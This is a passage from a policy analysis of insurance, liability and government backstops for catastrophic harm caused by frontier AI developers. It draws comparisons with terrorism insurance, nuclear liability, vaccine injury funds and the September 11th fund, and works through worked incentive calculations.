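The government may therefore make money on a moderately large attack and lose money on a very large one. The surcharge does nothing to encourage precautions, because an attack may never happen, and if one does, commercial policyholders across the country pay the surcharge however well they protected their buildings.

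Congress intended the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program to last three years but has extended it several times (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current law expires at the end of 2027. In 2026 both chambers passed seven-year extensions that differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House then passed the Senate's bill by 379 votes to 23 on 8 December (LegiList, 2026, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*). The bill would extend the programme to 2034 and was awaiting President Trump's signature (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

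These renewals achieved more than the flood programme's. Between 2003 and 2020 the deductible rose from 7 to 20 percent of premiums, and the trigger, the level of losses at which the government starts to pay, rose from $5 million to $200 million. A broker and an industry association told GAO that insurers could adapt because the changes were gradual and expected. This gives some support to Trout's idea of a sunset clause, though the 2019 renewal left the terms unchanged. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a proposal in a House committee to raise the trigger to $250 million and shorten the latest extension to five years, but the House's final bill did not include it.

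The programme has kept cover available. Naamane cites a 2024 Treasury report that found that terrorism insurance was generally available and affordable, and that most owners of commercial property continued to buy it. GAO expects that many insurers would limit cover or leave some markets if the programme ended.

The programme may have weakened precautions. Trout and colleagues call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. GAO likewise warns that if the government offered a similar backstop for cyberattacks without security requirements, some companies might rely on its help instead of investing in their defences.

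Moral hazard would probably be worse with AI insurance than with terrorism insurance. A business that buys terrorism insurance is a possible victim, and although it can strengthen its building, it has little influence over whether terrorists attack. A frontier developer has much more control over whether its model causes a catastrophe, so weakening its incentive to prevent one could do more damage.

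### Proposals for an AI backstop

In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues suggest a structure for AI similar to the nuclear one, with the government paying for losses above what private insurers and the industry can bear. They argue that by committing to this in advance, the government can ask for things like better security, more transparency or contributions from developers in return. Without that commitment, it would probably still end up paying for much of a disaster, but without having asked for these in return.

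CSIS similarly recommends that Congress prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages, after the government has built a database of AI incidents, because setting the terms without data on losses would be guesswork. It also insists that public money come on top of the industry's own capital, so that insurers and developers still lose money when something goes wrong.

CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch of roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In the text of their report, however, $500 million is the size of the first layer of cover under the nuclear law, and the low tens of billions is the size of catastrophe that would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. Trout and colleagues label the proportions in their diagram of AI cover "illustrative". CSIS says the exact figures matter less than the order in which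 the layers pay.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent bodies to verify AI systems, funded the CSIS report, which recommends that governments license such bodies. The July report has 37 authors, one of whom works at Fathom. The two reports are therefore not fully independent of each other, though this doesn't make the case for a backstop wrong.

CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". The government would avoid cash payments only if no catastrophe happened. If five developers each had a 0.2 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and the government promised to pay everything above $20 billion, its expected cost would be $9.8 billion a year. Developers could also change their behavior because of the promise, long before anyone made a claim.

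### How far each layer steers a developer

Suppose one of these five developers, each with $100 billion in assets, could halve its yearly chance of causing the catastrophe by spending $300 million a year on a safety measure. Suppose also that a law modelled on the nuclear one requires $500 million of private cover, makes the five share the next $19.5 billion equally, and frees them from any further liability.

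| Part of the loss | Who pays | Expected loss the measure prevents each year |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The private insurer | $500,000 |
| Next $19.5 billion | The five developers | $19.5 million |
| Remaining $980 billion | The government | $980 million |

If the insurer passes on its whole saving, the developer saves $500,000 a year on its premium. It also saves $3.9 million a year on its fifth of the industry's expected payments. The total of $4.4 million a year is far below the cost of the measure. With no programme, the developer would save $100 million a year, because a catastrophe would cost it everything it had.

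In this example the scheme removes more than 95 percent of the developer's financial incentive to be careful. The insurer could still insist on the measure as a condition of cover, but it would have only $500 million at stake. Other developers would have little reason to press for the measure, even if they could see everything the developer did, because it saves the whole industry and its insurers only $20 million a year.

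The cap on liability causes most of the damage to incentives. The government could instead pay the victims and then recover as much as possible from the developer, as it does from oil companies after a spill. That would put the developer's $100 billion back at risk and restore the $100 million incentive, but the recovery would bankrupt the developer.

A larger industry pool would also help if it were very large. The measure costs $300 million and lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points, so it saves the industry money only if the developers and their insurers together would bear more than $300 billion of the loss.

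### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a pool that could be that large. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would owe the rest. Friedman models this on the guaranty associations in American states, through which insurers pay the claims owed by a failed insurer.

In the example, the developer that caused the $1 trillion catastrophe would lose its $100 billion, and the other four could lose up to $100 billion each. The measure would then save each of the five developers $100 million a year, or $500 million in total. The four rivals could agree to contribute $60 million each towards the measure, leaving the developer to pay the remaining $60 million, and each of the five would come out $40 million ahead.

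Friedman expects developers to make agreements of this kind. They might share techniques for keeping AI systems under control, commit to common safety practices or pay for outside audits of one another. They might also form a mutual insurer that charges riskier members more. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but suggests that Congress exempt them explicitly to remove any doubt.

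Nuclear operators monitor one another closely, but the shared payments may not be the reason. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a severe accident, an operator could expect to pay only about $150,000 a year, for each of its reactors, toward accidents at the other 94. Operators were probably motivated more by the fear that one more accident would turn the public against nuclear power. Rival AI developers would have far more money at stake under Friedman's proposal, and they also share a reputation.

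As in a mutual, though, each company would want to hide its unreleased models and research from the others. Independent inspectors could partly solve this problem, but each company would prefer that the other three pay for them, since it would benefit from safer competitors whether or not it paid.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each developer is. He suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure a developer's size, so the formula would have the same weakness as a fee on computing power.

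A formula that measured care could be much more effective. Suppose the catastrophe would cause $400 billion of damage, so the four other developers would owe $300 billion between them. If all five are equally risky, each pays a quarter of that bill when another causes a disaster, and can expect to pay $600 million a year on average. If one developer halved its own risk and the formula reflected this, it would owe a seventh of each bill instead of a quarter. It would save $257 million a year on other developers' catastrophes and $100 million on its own, enough to justify the $300 million measure. Under a formula based on size, it would save only the $100 million.

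Spreading the cost creates moral hazard if the other developers pay too soon. Friedman's main safeguard is that they would owe nothing until the responsible developer had run out of money. He would consider exceptions, for example if that developer was close to a major safety breakthrough and its assets might otherwise go to a less scrupulous company. But any developer could claim to be in that position, so developers could again hope to be rescued. To limit this, he suggests treating the other developers' payments as loans to the rescued developer.

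The other developers might also be unable to pay the bill. Much of their value depends on expected profits from AI, and a catastrophe could destroy those expectations across the industry. If the four rivals lost half their value, they could pay at most $200 billion instead of $400 billion. The bill could then bankrupt companies that had done nothing wrong, and the government would face pressure to rescue them. Instalments like those in the nuclear law would reduce this danger, but victims would wait longer for their money.

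Friedman also accepts that his proposal depends on courts finding the first developer liable. If the law protected that developer from most claims, its rivals would have no unpaid damages to cover and no reason to watch it.

### A risk-priced fee on the top layer

Even if all five developers lost everything they had, they would pay for only half of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Only charging them in advance could make them take the other half into account.

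Suppose the government keeps the nuclear-style layers and charges each developer a fee equal to the expected cost of the $980 billion the government has promised to pay. The fee would be $1.96 billion a year without the safety measure and $980 million with it. If the agency could assess the difference perfectly, the developer would save $980 million in fees, so it would be willing to pay $300 million for the measure.

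A less accurate fee could still persuade the developer if it reflected at least about 30 percent of the fall in risk. That is almost the same share as when the government covers the whole loss, because the top layer contains 98 percent of the loss. Adding private insurance underneath therefore leaves the government with almost the same pricing problem. Recovering the first $100 billion from the developer, and charging only for losses above that, would again lower the required share to about 22 percent.

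The agency would also have to charge each developer directly. If it sent one bill to the industry pool and the five members split it equally, the careful developer would keep only a fifth of the saving, as it would under a common rate for computing power. The other four could pay that developer to adopt the measure, but that would require the same trust and inspections as Friedman's proposal.

Keeping private insurers could still help the agency set its fee, because they could pass on what their inspectors found about a developer's security and monitoring. The government may also know things that insurers don't. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. An agency with both kinds of evidence would be better placed to judge a developer than an insurer or an official working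 alone.

But the evidence from the private layer would be most useful for accidents of the size that insurers cover. With a $500 million limit, an insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would therefore concentrate on whatever makes a claim most likely, which could be an ordinary software failure. If the agency copied the differences between private premiums, it might give its largest discounts to developers that were good at preventing ordinary failures rather than catastrophes.

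When the agency can't estimate how much a precaution reduces the risk, it could require the precaution and fine developers that don't take it. The Department of Energy already combines government cover with fines for its nuclear contractors. If officials were certain to detect the violation, a $400 million fine for operating without the $300 million measure would persuade the developer to adopt it. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the fine would need to exceed $600 million.

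## Paying victims and answering for mistakes

A fee can make a developer more careful even if none of the money goes to victims. But to pay victims, someone has to rule that the disaster was a covered AI catastrophe, establish its cause, value each person's loss and find the money.

| Step | Private liability insurance | Trout's 2024 programme | No-fault public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Whatever the policy says | Disaster scenarios that an agency chooses | Injuries defined in law |
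| How cause is shown | The victim proves that the developer is liable, or the insurer settles | Left open | Officials or judges decide, often with the help of presumptions |
| Who sets the amount | A court or a settlement, up to the policy limit | Left open | Officials or judges, often under caps |
| Where the money comes from | The insurer's reserves | Presumably the federal budget | A tax or levy |

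Trout focuses on how to set the fee. He doesn't describe a process for handling claims or a reserve for paying them, and he recommends spending the fees on safety research and other public-interest AI programmes.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Lawmakers, campaigners and companies have drafted several definitions of catastrophic harm. Fortune (2026) reports the threshold in SB 3444, the failed Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, and notes that Anthropic backed an opposing bill. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented its own draft bill to federal lawmakers in October 2026. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account of the draft's threshold and calls the bill a bad joke.

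| Text | People harmed | Damage | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | The developer escapes liability if it met certain conditions |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries | $1 billion | The developer is strictly liable |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | The government may block the model if the danger is foreseeable and imminent |

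A fixed threshold can leave a developer better off when an accident does more damage. Under SB 3444, a developer that met the conditions could still have been sued over an accident costing $900 million but not over one costing $1.1 billion. An indemnity that covered the whole bill once damage passed $1 billion would have the same fault. The government could avoid this by making the developer pay the first $1 billion of every disaster.

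The law also has to define what counts as damage and what counts as a single event. If a cyberattack destroys $400 million of equipment and costs businesses $3 billion in lost sales, it crosses a $1 billion threshold only if lost sales count. If a faulty AI agent empties 1,000 companies' bank accounts of $2 million each, a court would have to decide whether that was one $2 billion catastrophe or 1,000 small accidents. A similar dispute followed the September 11 attacks, when the World Trade Center's leaseholder argued that two planes meant two events, which would have doubled an insurance payout of about $3.5 billion. The last insurers settled in 2007.

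Somebody then has to certify that the disaster meets the definition. Under the terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury secretary decides after consulting other officials, and no court can review the decision. The Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, although President Obama had called it an act of terrorism. Under the nuclear law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which strips the operator of several legal defences. The commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify.

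Both examples show a weakness in leaving the decision to the government. If the government has promised to pay for AI catastrophes, certifying one commits the Treasury to a huge bill, so officials may be tempted to refuse and blame the wording of the law. Congress could reduce this temptation by giving the job to a panel outside the paying agency, setting a deadline of perhaps 60 days and letting victims appeal.

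### The Merck dispute

Private insurers decide whether a loss is covered, and a policyholder who disagrees has to sue. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It infected more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. The American and British governments later attributed the malware to Russia's military.

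Merck had property insurance that covered damage to data and software. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Merck sued them in New Jersey in 2018. A trial judge ruled in its favour, and in May 2023 an appeals court agreed that the exclusion did not extend to a cyberattack on a company that had no part in the conflict. About $700 million was still in dispute by then. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

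The dispute ended six and a half years after the attack. Merck had enough money to wait that long, but a small business or an injured family would not. The insurers had also set premiums without knowing whether their policies covered such attacks, so the premiums couldn't have reflected the risk accurately.

Insurers responded by changing the wording of their policies. Since 31 March 2023 Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The exclusion makes the insurer's position clearer, but it removes cover for the attacks that would do the most damage. It also makes payment depend on who was behind the attack, which may take months to establish. The American and British governments blamed Russia for NotPetya nearly eight months after it began.

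An AI programme would face the same problem if a hostile government used an American model to attack a power grid. A war exclusion would leave the victims without cover, and US officials would have to say who was responsible, knowing that their answer determined whether the government had to pay. Congress could avoid this by covering misuse of a model whoever was responsible. The agency would then have to account for the risk of attacks by foreign governments when it set the fee.

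### Showing that AI caused the harm

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so victims first have to show that the developer is liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes two disputes that could delay that step. One is whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. The other is how to divide responsibility among the companies involved, such as the model's maker and a cloud provider.

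Eastland adds that both the developer and the business using a model shape what it does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says in her article that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility.

Liability channelling would largely settle in advance who owes victims compensation. Trout would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for the risks his programme covers, so victims wouldn't have to work out whether the fault lay with the model, the business that deployed it or the cloud provider. He considers this as important as the fee. But a business that carelessly removed a safeguard would owe the victims nothing. The law could let the developer or the government recover some of the cost from such a business.

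Channelling doesn't help when the harm might have happened without any AI. Suppose terrorists have a 10 percent chance of making a dangerous virus on their own and a 15 percent chance with help from a model. If they succeed with the model's help, there is a one in three chance that they would have failed without it. American courts normally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so they would award victims nothing from the developer. Over many such attacks, the developer would pay nothing, although its model had caused a third of the harm.

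Courts could instead make the developer pay a third of the damages in every case, but then each victim would receive only a third of their losses. A public programme can separate what the developer pays from what victims receive. The agency would charge the developer for the extra 5 percentage points of risk, and the fund would pay victims in full once investigators had shown that the attackers used a frontier model in a way that mattered to the attack.

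### The vaccine injury programme

The United States already has a fund that pays people without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several companies out of the vaccine business, and in 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program to protect the vaccine supply and compensate the few people whom vaccines harm.

An excise tax on vaccines pays for the programme. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. The tax is the same whether a vaccine causes many injuries or hardly any, so it gives a manufacturer no reason to make a safer one. The government relies instead on licensing and monitoring to keep vaccines safe.

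An injured person files a claim against the health secretary in a federal court. Special masters, who are judges specialising in these cases, decide the claim. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must begin. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, for example, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. People with injuries outside the table must prove that a vaccine caused them.

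By 2025 the programme had decided roughly 25,000 claims and paid just under half, at a total cost of more than $5 billion. Ordinary claims succeed more often than that, because the total includes more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism, which the special masters rejected. About seven in ten of the decided claims filed since 2006 ended in payment. Most payments come from settlements in which the government hasn't accepted that the vaccine caused the injury.

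The programme is slower than Congress intended. The law gives a special master 240 days to decide a claim, not counting pauses, but most claims take two to three years. It also allows only eight special masters, who together decide somewhat more than 1,000 claims a year. At that pace, 100,000 claims from an AI catastrophe would take most of a century.

In 1986, Congress capped payments at $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. It has never raised either cap. To keep up with inflation, each would have to be above $700,000.

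A similar fund with stricter rules can pay far fewer claimants. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate federal programme, which generally allows only one year to file, doesn't pay lawyers' fees or compensate for pain, and offers no appeal to a court. By 2025 it had received more than 10,000 COVID-19 claims and paid a few dozen. Congress could likewise create a no-fault fund for AI victims that pays most of them nothing.

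The vaccine injury programme also became a political target in 2025. In July the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused it of failing to compensate people quickly and fairly and promised to fix it. The same month, Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to remove manufacturers' protection from lawsuits. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reduced the number of vaccines it recommended for every child. Congress designed the programme around vaccines recommended for routine use in children, though vaccines already covered don't automatically lose coverage when the recommendation changes.

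The secretary can also revise the injury table by regulation after a public consultation. If he added a common condition, thousands of people could collect without proving that a vaccine caused it. The fund holds more than $4 billion, so about 4,000 awards of $1 million would empty it. An AI fund that presumed causes would need a similar table, and whoever controlled the table could make the fund pay far less or far more without asking Congress for money.

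### A European compensation fund

An academic proposal would create a similar fund in the European Union to compensate for death, physical injury and recognised psychological harm caused by systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Victims wouldn't have to prove that a system was defective. One official would decide simple claims, and a panel of three would decide complicated ones. The systems' developers would finance the fund, but if a developer was based outside the EU, the system's distributor would contribute instead.

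The proposal takes ideas from several existing funds, including the international fund for oil spills from tankers. A tanker's owner is strictly liable for a spill up to a limit, and the fund pays victims when the owner can't, or when the damage exceeds the limit. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the fund.

When the proposal appeared, the European Commission was planning a directive to help victims prove fault in AI cases, but it has since withdrawn that plan. A revised product liability directive remains, which treats software as a product and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It helps some claimants prove a defect, but like any liability rule, it can't make a bankrupt developer pay.

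The fund would suit accidents better than catastrophes. It excludes property damage, so it would pay nothing for most losses from a cyberattack. It also depends on the AI Act's high-risk category, which mainly covers particular uses, such as safety components in machines. The Act deals with general-purpose models separately, so a criminal's misuse of a frontier model might fall outside the fund. The proposal doesn't specify how contributions would vary with risk, and it leaves the question of whether the fund would weaken prevention to future research.

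Its most useful idea for a larger programme is that the fund could pay victims and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims wouldn't have to wait for companies to settle their dispute, and a careless developer would still risk losing money. Full indemnification would rule this out, because the government would have promised to pay the developer's share. The government could recover the money if it left developers liable up to the value of their assets.

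### The size of the bill

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund is a better guide to paying many people at once. Congress created it within two weeks of the attacks to protect the airlines from lawsuits. Families who accepted its money gave up the right to sue. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran it, paid out about $7 billion in under three years, and 97 percent of the families who had lost someone took part.

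Awards for a death averaged about $2 million but ranged from $250,000 to more than $7 million, because the law required Feinberg to consider what each victim would have earned. Compensating for 100,000 deaths would cost $200 billion at that average, or $25 billion under the vaccine programme's cap.

An agency shouldn't base its fee on either figure, because developers should pay for the full risk even if Congress limits what it pays victims. At the $10 million that American regulators assign to a life, the harm from 100,000 deaths would be $1 trillion. A fee based on capped payments of $250,000 would reflect only 2.5 percent of that, so developers would have much less reason to prevent the deaths.

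Even fees that reflected the full risk wouldn't raise enough money to compensate victims. If five developers each paid $2 billion a year, the government would collect $100 billion in ten years, a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. Spending the fees on research, as Trout recommends, would therefore hurt victims less than it might seem. It would also keep a large fund from building up. Congress stopped charging most banks for deposit insurance because that fund was full.

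Victims most need a law that commits the government to pay without another vote. Under full indemnification, Congress would have to write that commitment into the programme. A reserve of perhaps $20 billion would still be worth keeping so that officials could pay for hospital treatment and housing in the first weeks.

Victims of an insured developer would have to share its insurance cover and assets. If they were owed $100 billion and could collect $2 billion from the insurer and $18 billion from the company, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, less legal costs. Other creditors might claim part of that money. Sellers reports that Anthropic's share filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Customers with such promises could compete with victims for the company's remaining money.

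Many victims might also live abroad. An agency that based its charges on worldwide harm but compensated only Americans would deter risk correctly but leave foreign victims with nothing. Under one nuclear treaty, member countries contribute to an international fund that supplements the compensation the country responsible for the reactor must provide. Nothing similar exists for AI, and Congress would probably be reluctant to pay foreign victims unless other governments agreed to pay American ones.

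### What the public learns about the developer

Besides seeking compensation, a plaintiff in a lawsuit can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and a trial can show the public what a company knew. Trout counts less litigation as an advantage of his programme, but it could also mean that less of this evidence comes out.

How much an indemnity reduced developers' public accountability would depend on its form. If the government paid what a court ordered a developer to pay, the lawsuit would still take place. If victims had to claim from a fund instead, the developer might not be involved. In the US vaccine injury programme, for example, manufacturers aren't parties to claims, and claimants have no automatic right to demand documents. The special master decides whether a vaccine caused an injury and doesn't need to ask whether the manufacturer ignored a warning. A claimant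 can reject the result and sue, but a 2011 Supreme Court decision bars the argument that a vaccine's design was defective.

Private insurance wouldn't guarantee disclosure either. The insurer usually controls the defence and can end a case with a confidential settlement. A cap on liability makes this more likely, because once a developer has agreed to pay the maximum, victims can't get more money by continuing the case.

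Congress could separate investigation from payment, as it has with aviation. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes what it finds, whatever happens to the families' lawsuits. A similar board for AI would need the power to preserve a model and its records after an accident.

Inspectors inside a company could also preserve evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company has begun working with some. They can disagree with the company before a disaster, when warnings are most useful, but they are in a weak position to publish their warnings if their access depends on the company's consent.

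A developer that lied to the agency should lose its indemnity, but the victims shouldn't go unpaid because of the lie. The government could pay them in full, then recover the money from the developer and fine executives who had hidden the risk. The prospect of losing the indemnity would give developers a reason to answer the agency's questions honestly.

### Who corrects a bad price

Either a government official or a private insurer could charge a developer too little, but different people would notice the mistake in each case, and they would have different powers to respond.

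A developer could challenge its government fee in court as too high, but hardly anyone could challenge a fee as too low. Federal courts usually require a plaintiff to have suffered a specific injury, and a slightly higher risk that everyone shares probably wouldn't qualify. Victims of a catastrophe would also struggle to sue the agency, because federal law shields the government from claims over officials' policy judgements. Like lobbying, the threat of lawsuits would therefore tend to push fees down.

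Auditors could counter this pressure. GAO has documented the shortfall in flood premiums for years, but it can only recommend changes, and Congress has often ignored it. Elections are an even less precise check on fees. Voters can remove a government after a disaster, but few will choose a candidate because of the fee for training an AI model, and the officials who set that fee may have left office long before the disaster.

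A private insurer that charges too little loses its own money, so its shareholders have reason to object. According to CSIS, state regulators also monitor insurers' solvency and consumer protection but generally don't tell them which risks to cover. The regulators' national association adopted guidance in December 2023 on insurers' own use of AI, but it doesn't apply to the customers they insure.

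Both checks consider losses only up to the policy limit. If an insurer sells a developer $2 billion of cover against a possible $1 trillion disaster, regulators will want to know whether the insurer could pay $2 billion, and shareholders will want to know whether the premium justifies risking that amount. Neither group has a reason to ask about the remaining $998 billion in losses.

Insurers would probably sell much of this cover in the "surplus lines" market, which handles unusual risks that ordinary insurers refuse. States regulate prices and policy wording less closely there, and the funds that pay claims when an insurer fails generally don't cover these policies. If one disaster bankrupted such an insurer, victims might not receive even the $2 billion.

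CSIS describes insurers as a regulator that nobody elected and says there is "something uncomfortable" about letting them set public safety standards. In their favor, it points out that Congress debated cybersecurity laws for decades and passed only narrow ones, while insurers changed their requirements as attacks changed. That is a good argument for letting insurers choose technical safeguards for risks they would pay for. It is a much weaker argument for letting them decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept, because the public would bear most of the loss.

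### Who pays when the fee is too low

If five developers each caused $2 billion of expected harm a year and the government charged each only $500 million, together they would underpay by $75 billion over ten years. If no catastrophe happened in that time, their shareholders would keep some of that money, their customers would benefit from lower prices, and hardly anyone would notice the underpayment.

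If one of the five developers then caused a $1 trillion disaster, the government's bill would be roughly $7,500 per American household. People who had never used the developer's products would owe as much as its best customers, and future taxpayers would repay much of the borrowing. The government couldn't collect the shortfall in fees from a bankrupt developer, and it would be hard to justify charging the other four for years of low fees that Congress had approved.

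Under private insurance, the public bears any harm above the policy limit and receives no fee for taking on that risk. An explicit government programme may set the fee inaccurately, but it gives taxpayers a figure that auditors can criticise.

But the government would have conflicting interests in setting that figure. It wants American AI companies to grow, partly because of competition with China, and CSIS describes AI insurance as a form of industrial policy. A low fee would be an easy way to help the industry, because the cost wouldn't appear until a disaster.

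The government also buys AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Trout suggests that an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security could estimate the damage from each disaster scenario. A department that relied on a developer's model would be reluctant to set a fee that forced the developer to stop. If a military use of the model contributed to the disaster, the government would decide claims about its own conduct and might classify the evidence.

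The conflict could also lead the government to overcharge a company. CSIS mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Whatever the reasons for that decision, an agency with wide discretion over fees could punish a developer that had quarrelled with the White House or reward a friendly one. A published formula would make either harder, though some of the evidence behind each fee would have to stay secret.

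Congress could partly solve this problem by separating the AI fee agency from the departments that buy or promote AI, and by paying the agency's staff from the fees. It made a similar separation for nuclear power. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Congress then gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Independence wouldn't remove political pressure, but an official whose only job was to estimate the risk would have less reason to underestimate it.

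### Liability in American politics

In late 2026 the Trump administration was relying on existing liability law instead of a new programme. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing law would work better than new rules. Trump rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand.

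On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned that "companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for companies that didn't. Legal experts told Eastland that current laws on cybersecurity and product liability might be too weak for the federal government to hold AI agents accountable.

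Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. His objection is sound for catastrophes, because liability on its own can't make a developer pay more than it has. He quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who complained that AI executives wanted an antitrust exemption "as a reward" and said Congress should make them liable instead. Friedman's plan for developers to share one another's unpaid damages might need such an exemption, so it could meet resistance even from politicians who favour liability.

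Anthropic has taken a position similar to Marcus's on combining regulation and liability. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. None of them concerns a compensation fund. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he also wrote that obeying the rules shouldn't protect AI companies from liability, and that regulation and product liability should work together.

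This position sets Anthropic apart from OpenAI, which supported the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from many claims. The position also seems more compatible with a fee charged on top of liability than with a scheme that takes over the liability. Still, a company gives up little by accepting liability for a catastrophe it could never pay for.

Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may not welcome Democrats' AI bills once they control Congress in January 2027. Parekh notes that any bill would still need the president's signature. An administration that considers existing liability law sufficient might accept compulsory insurance more readily than a new agency that charges developers fees, because insurance helps developers pay what they owe under that law.
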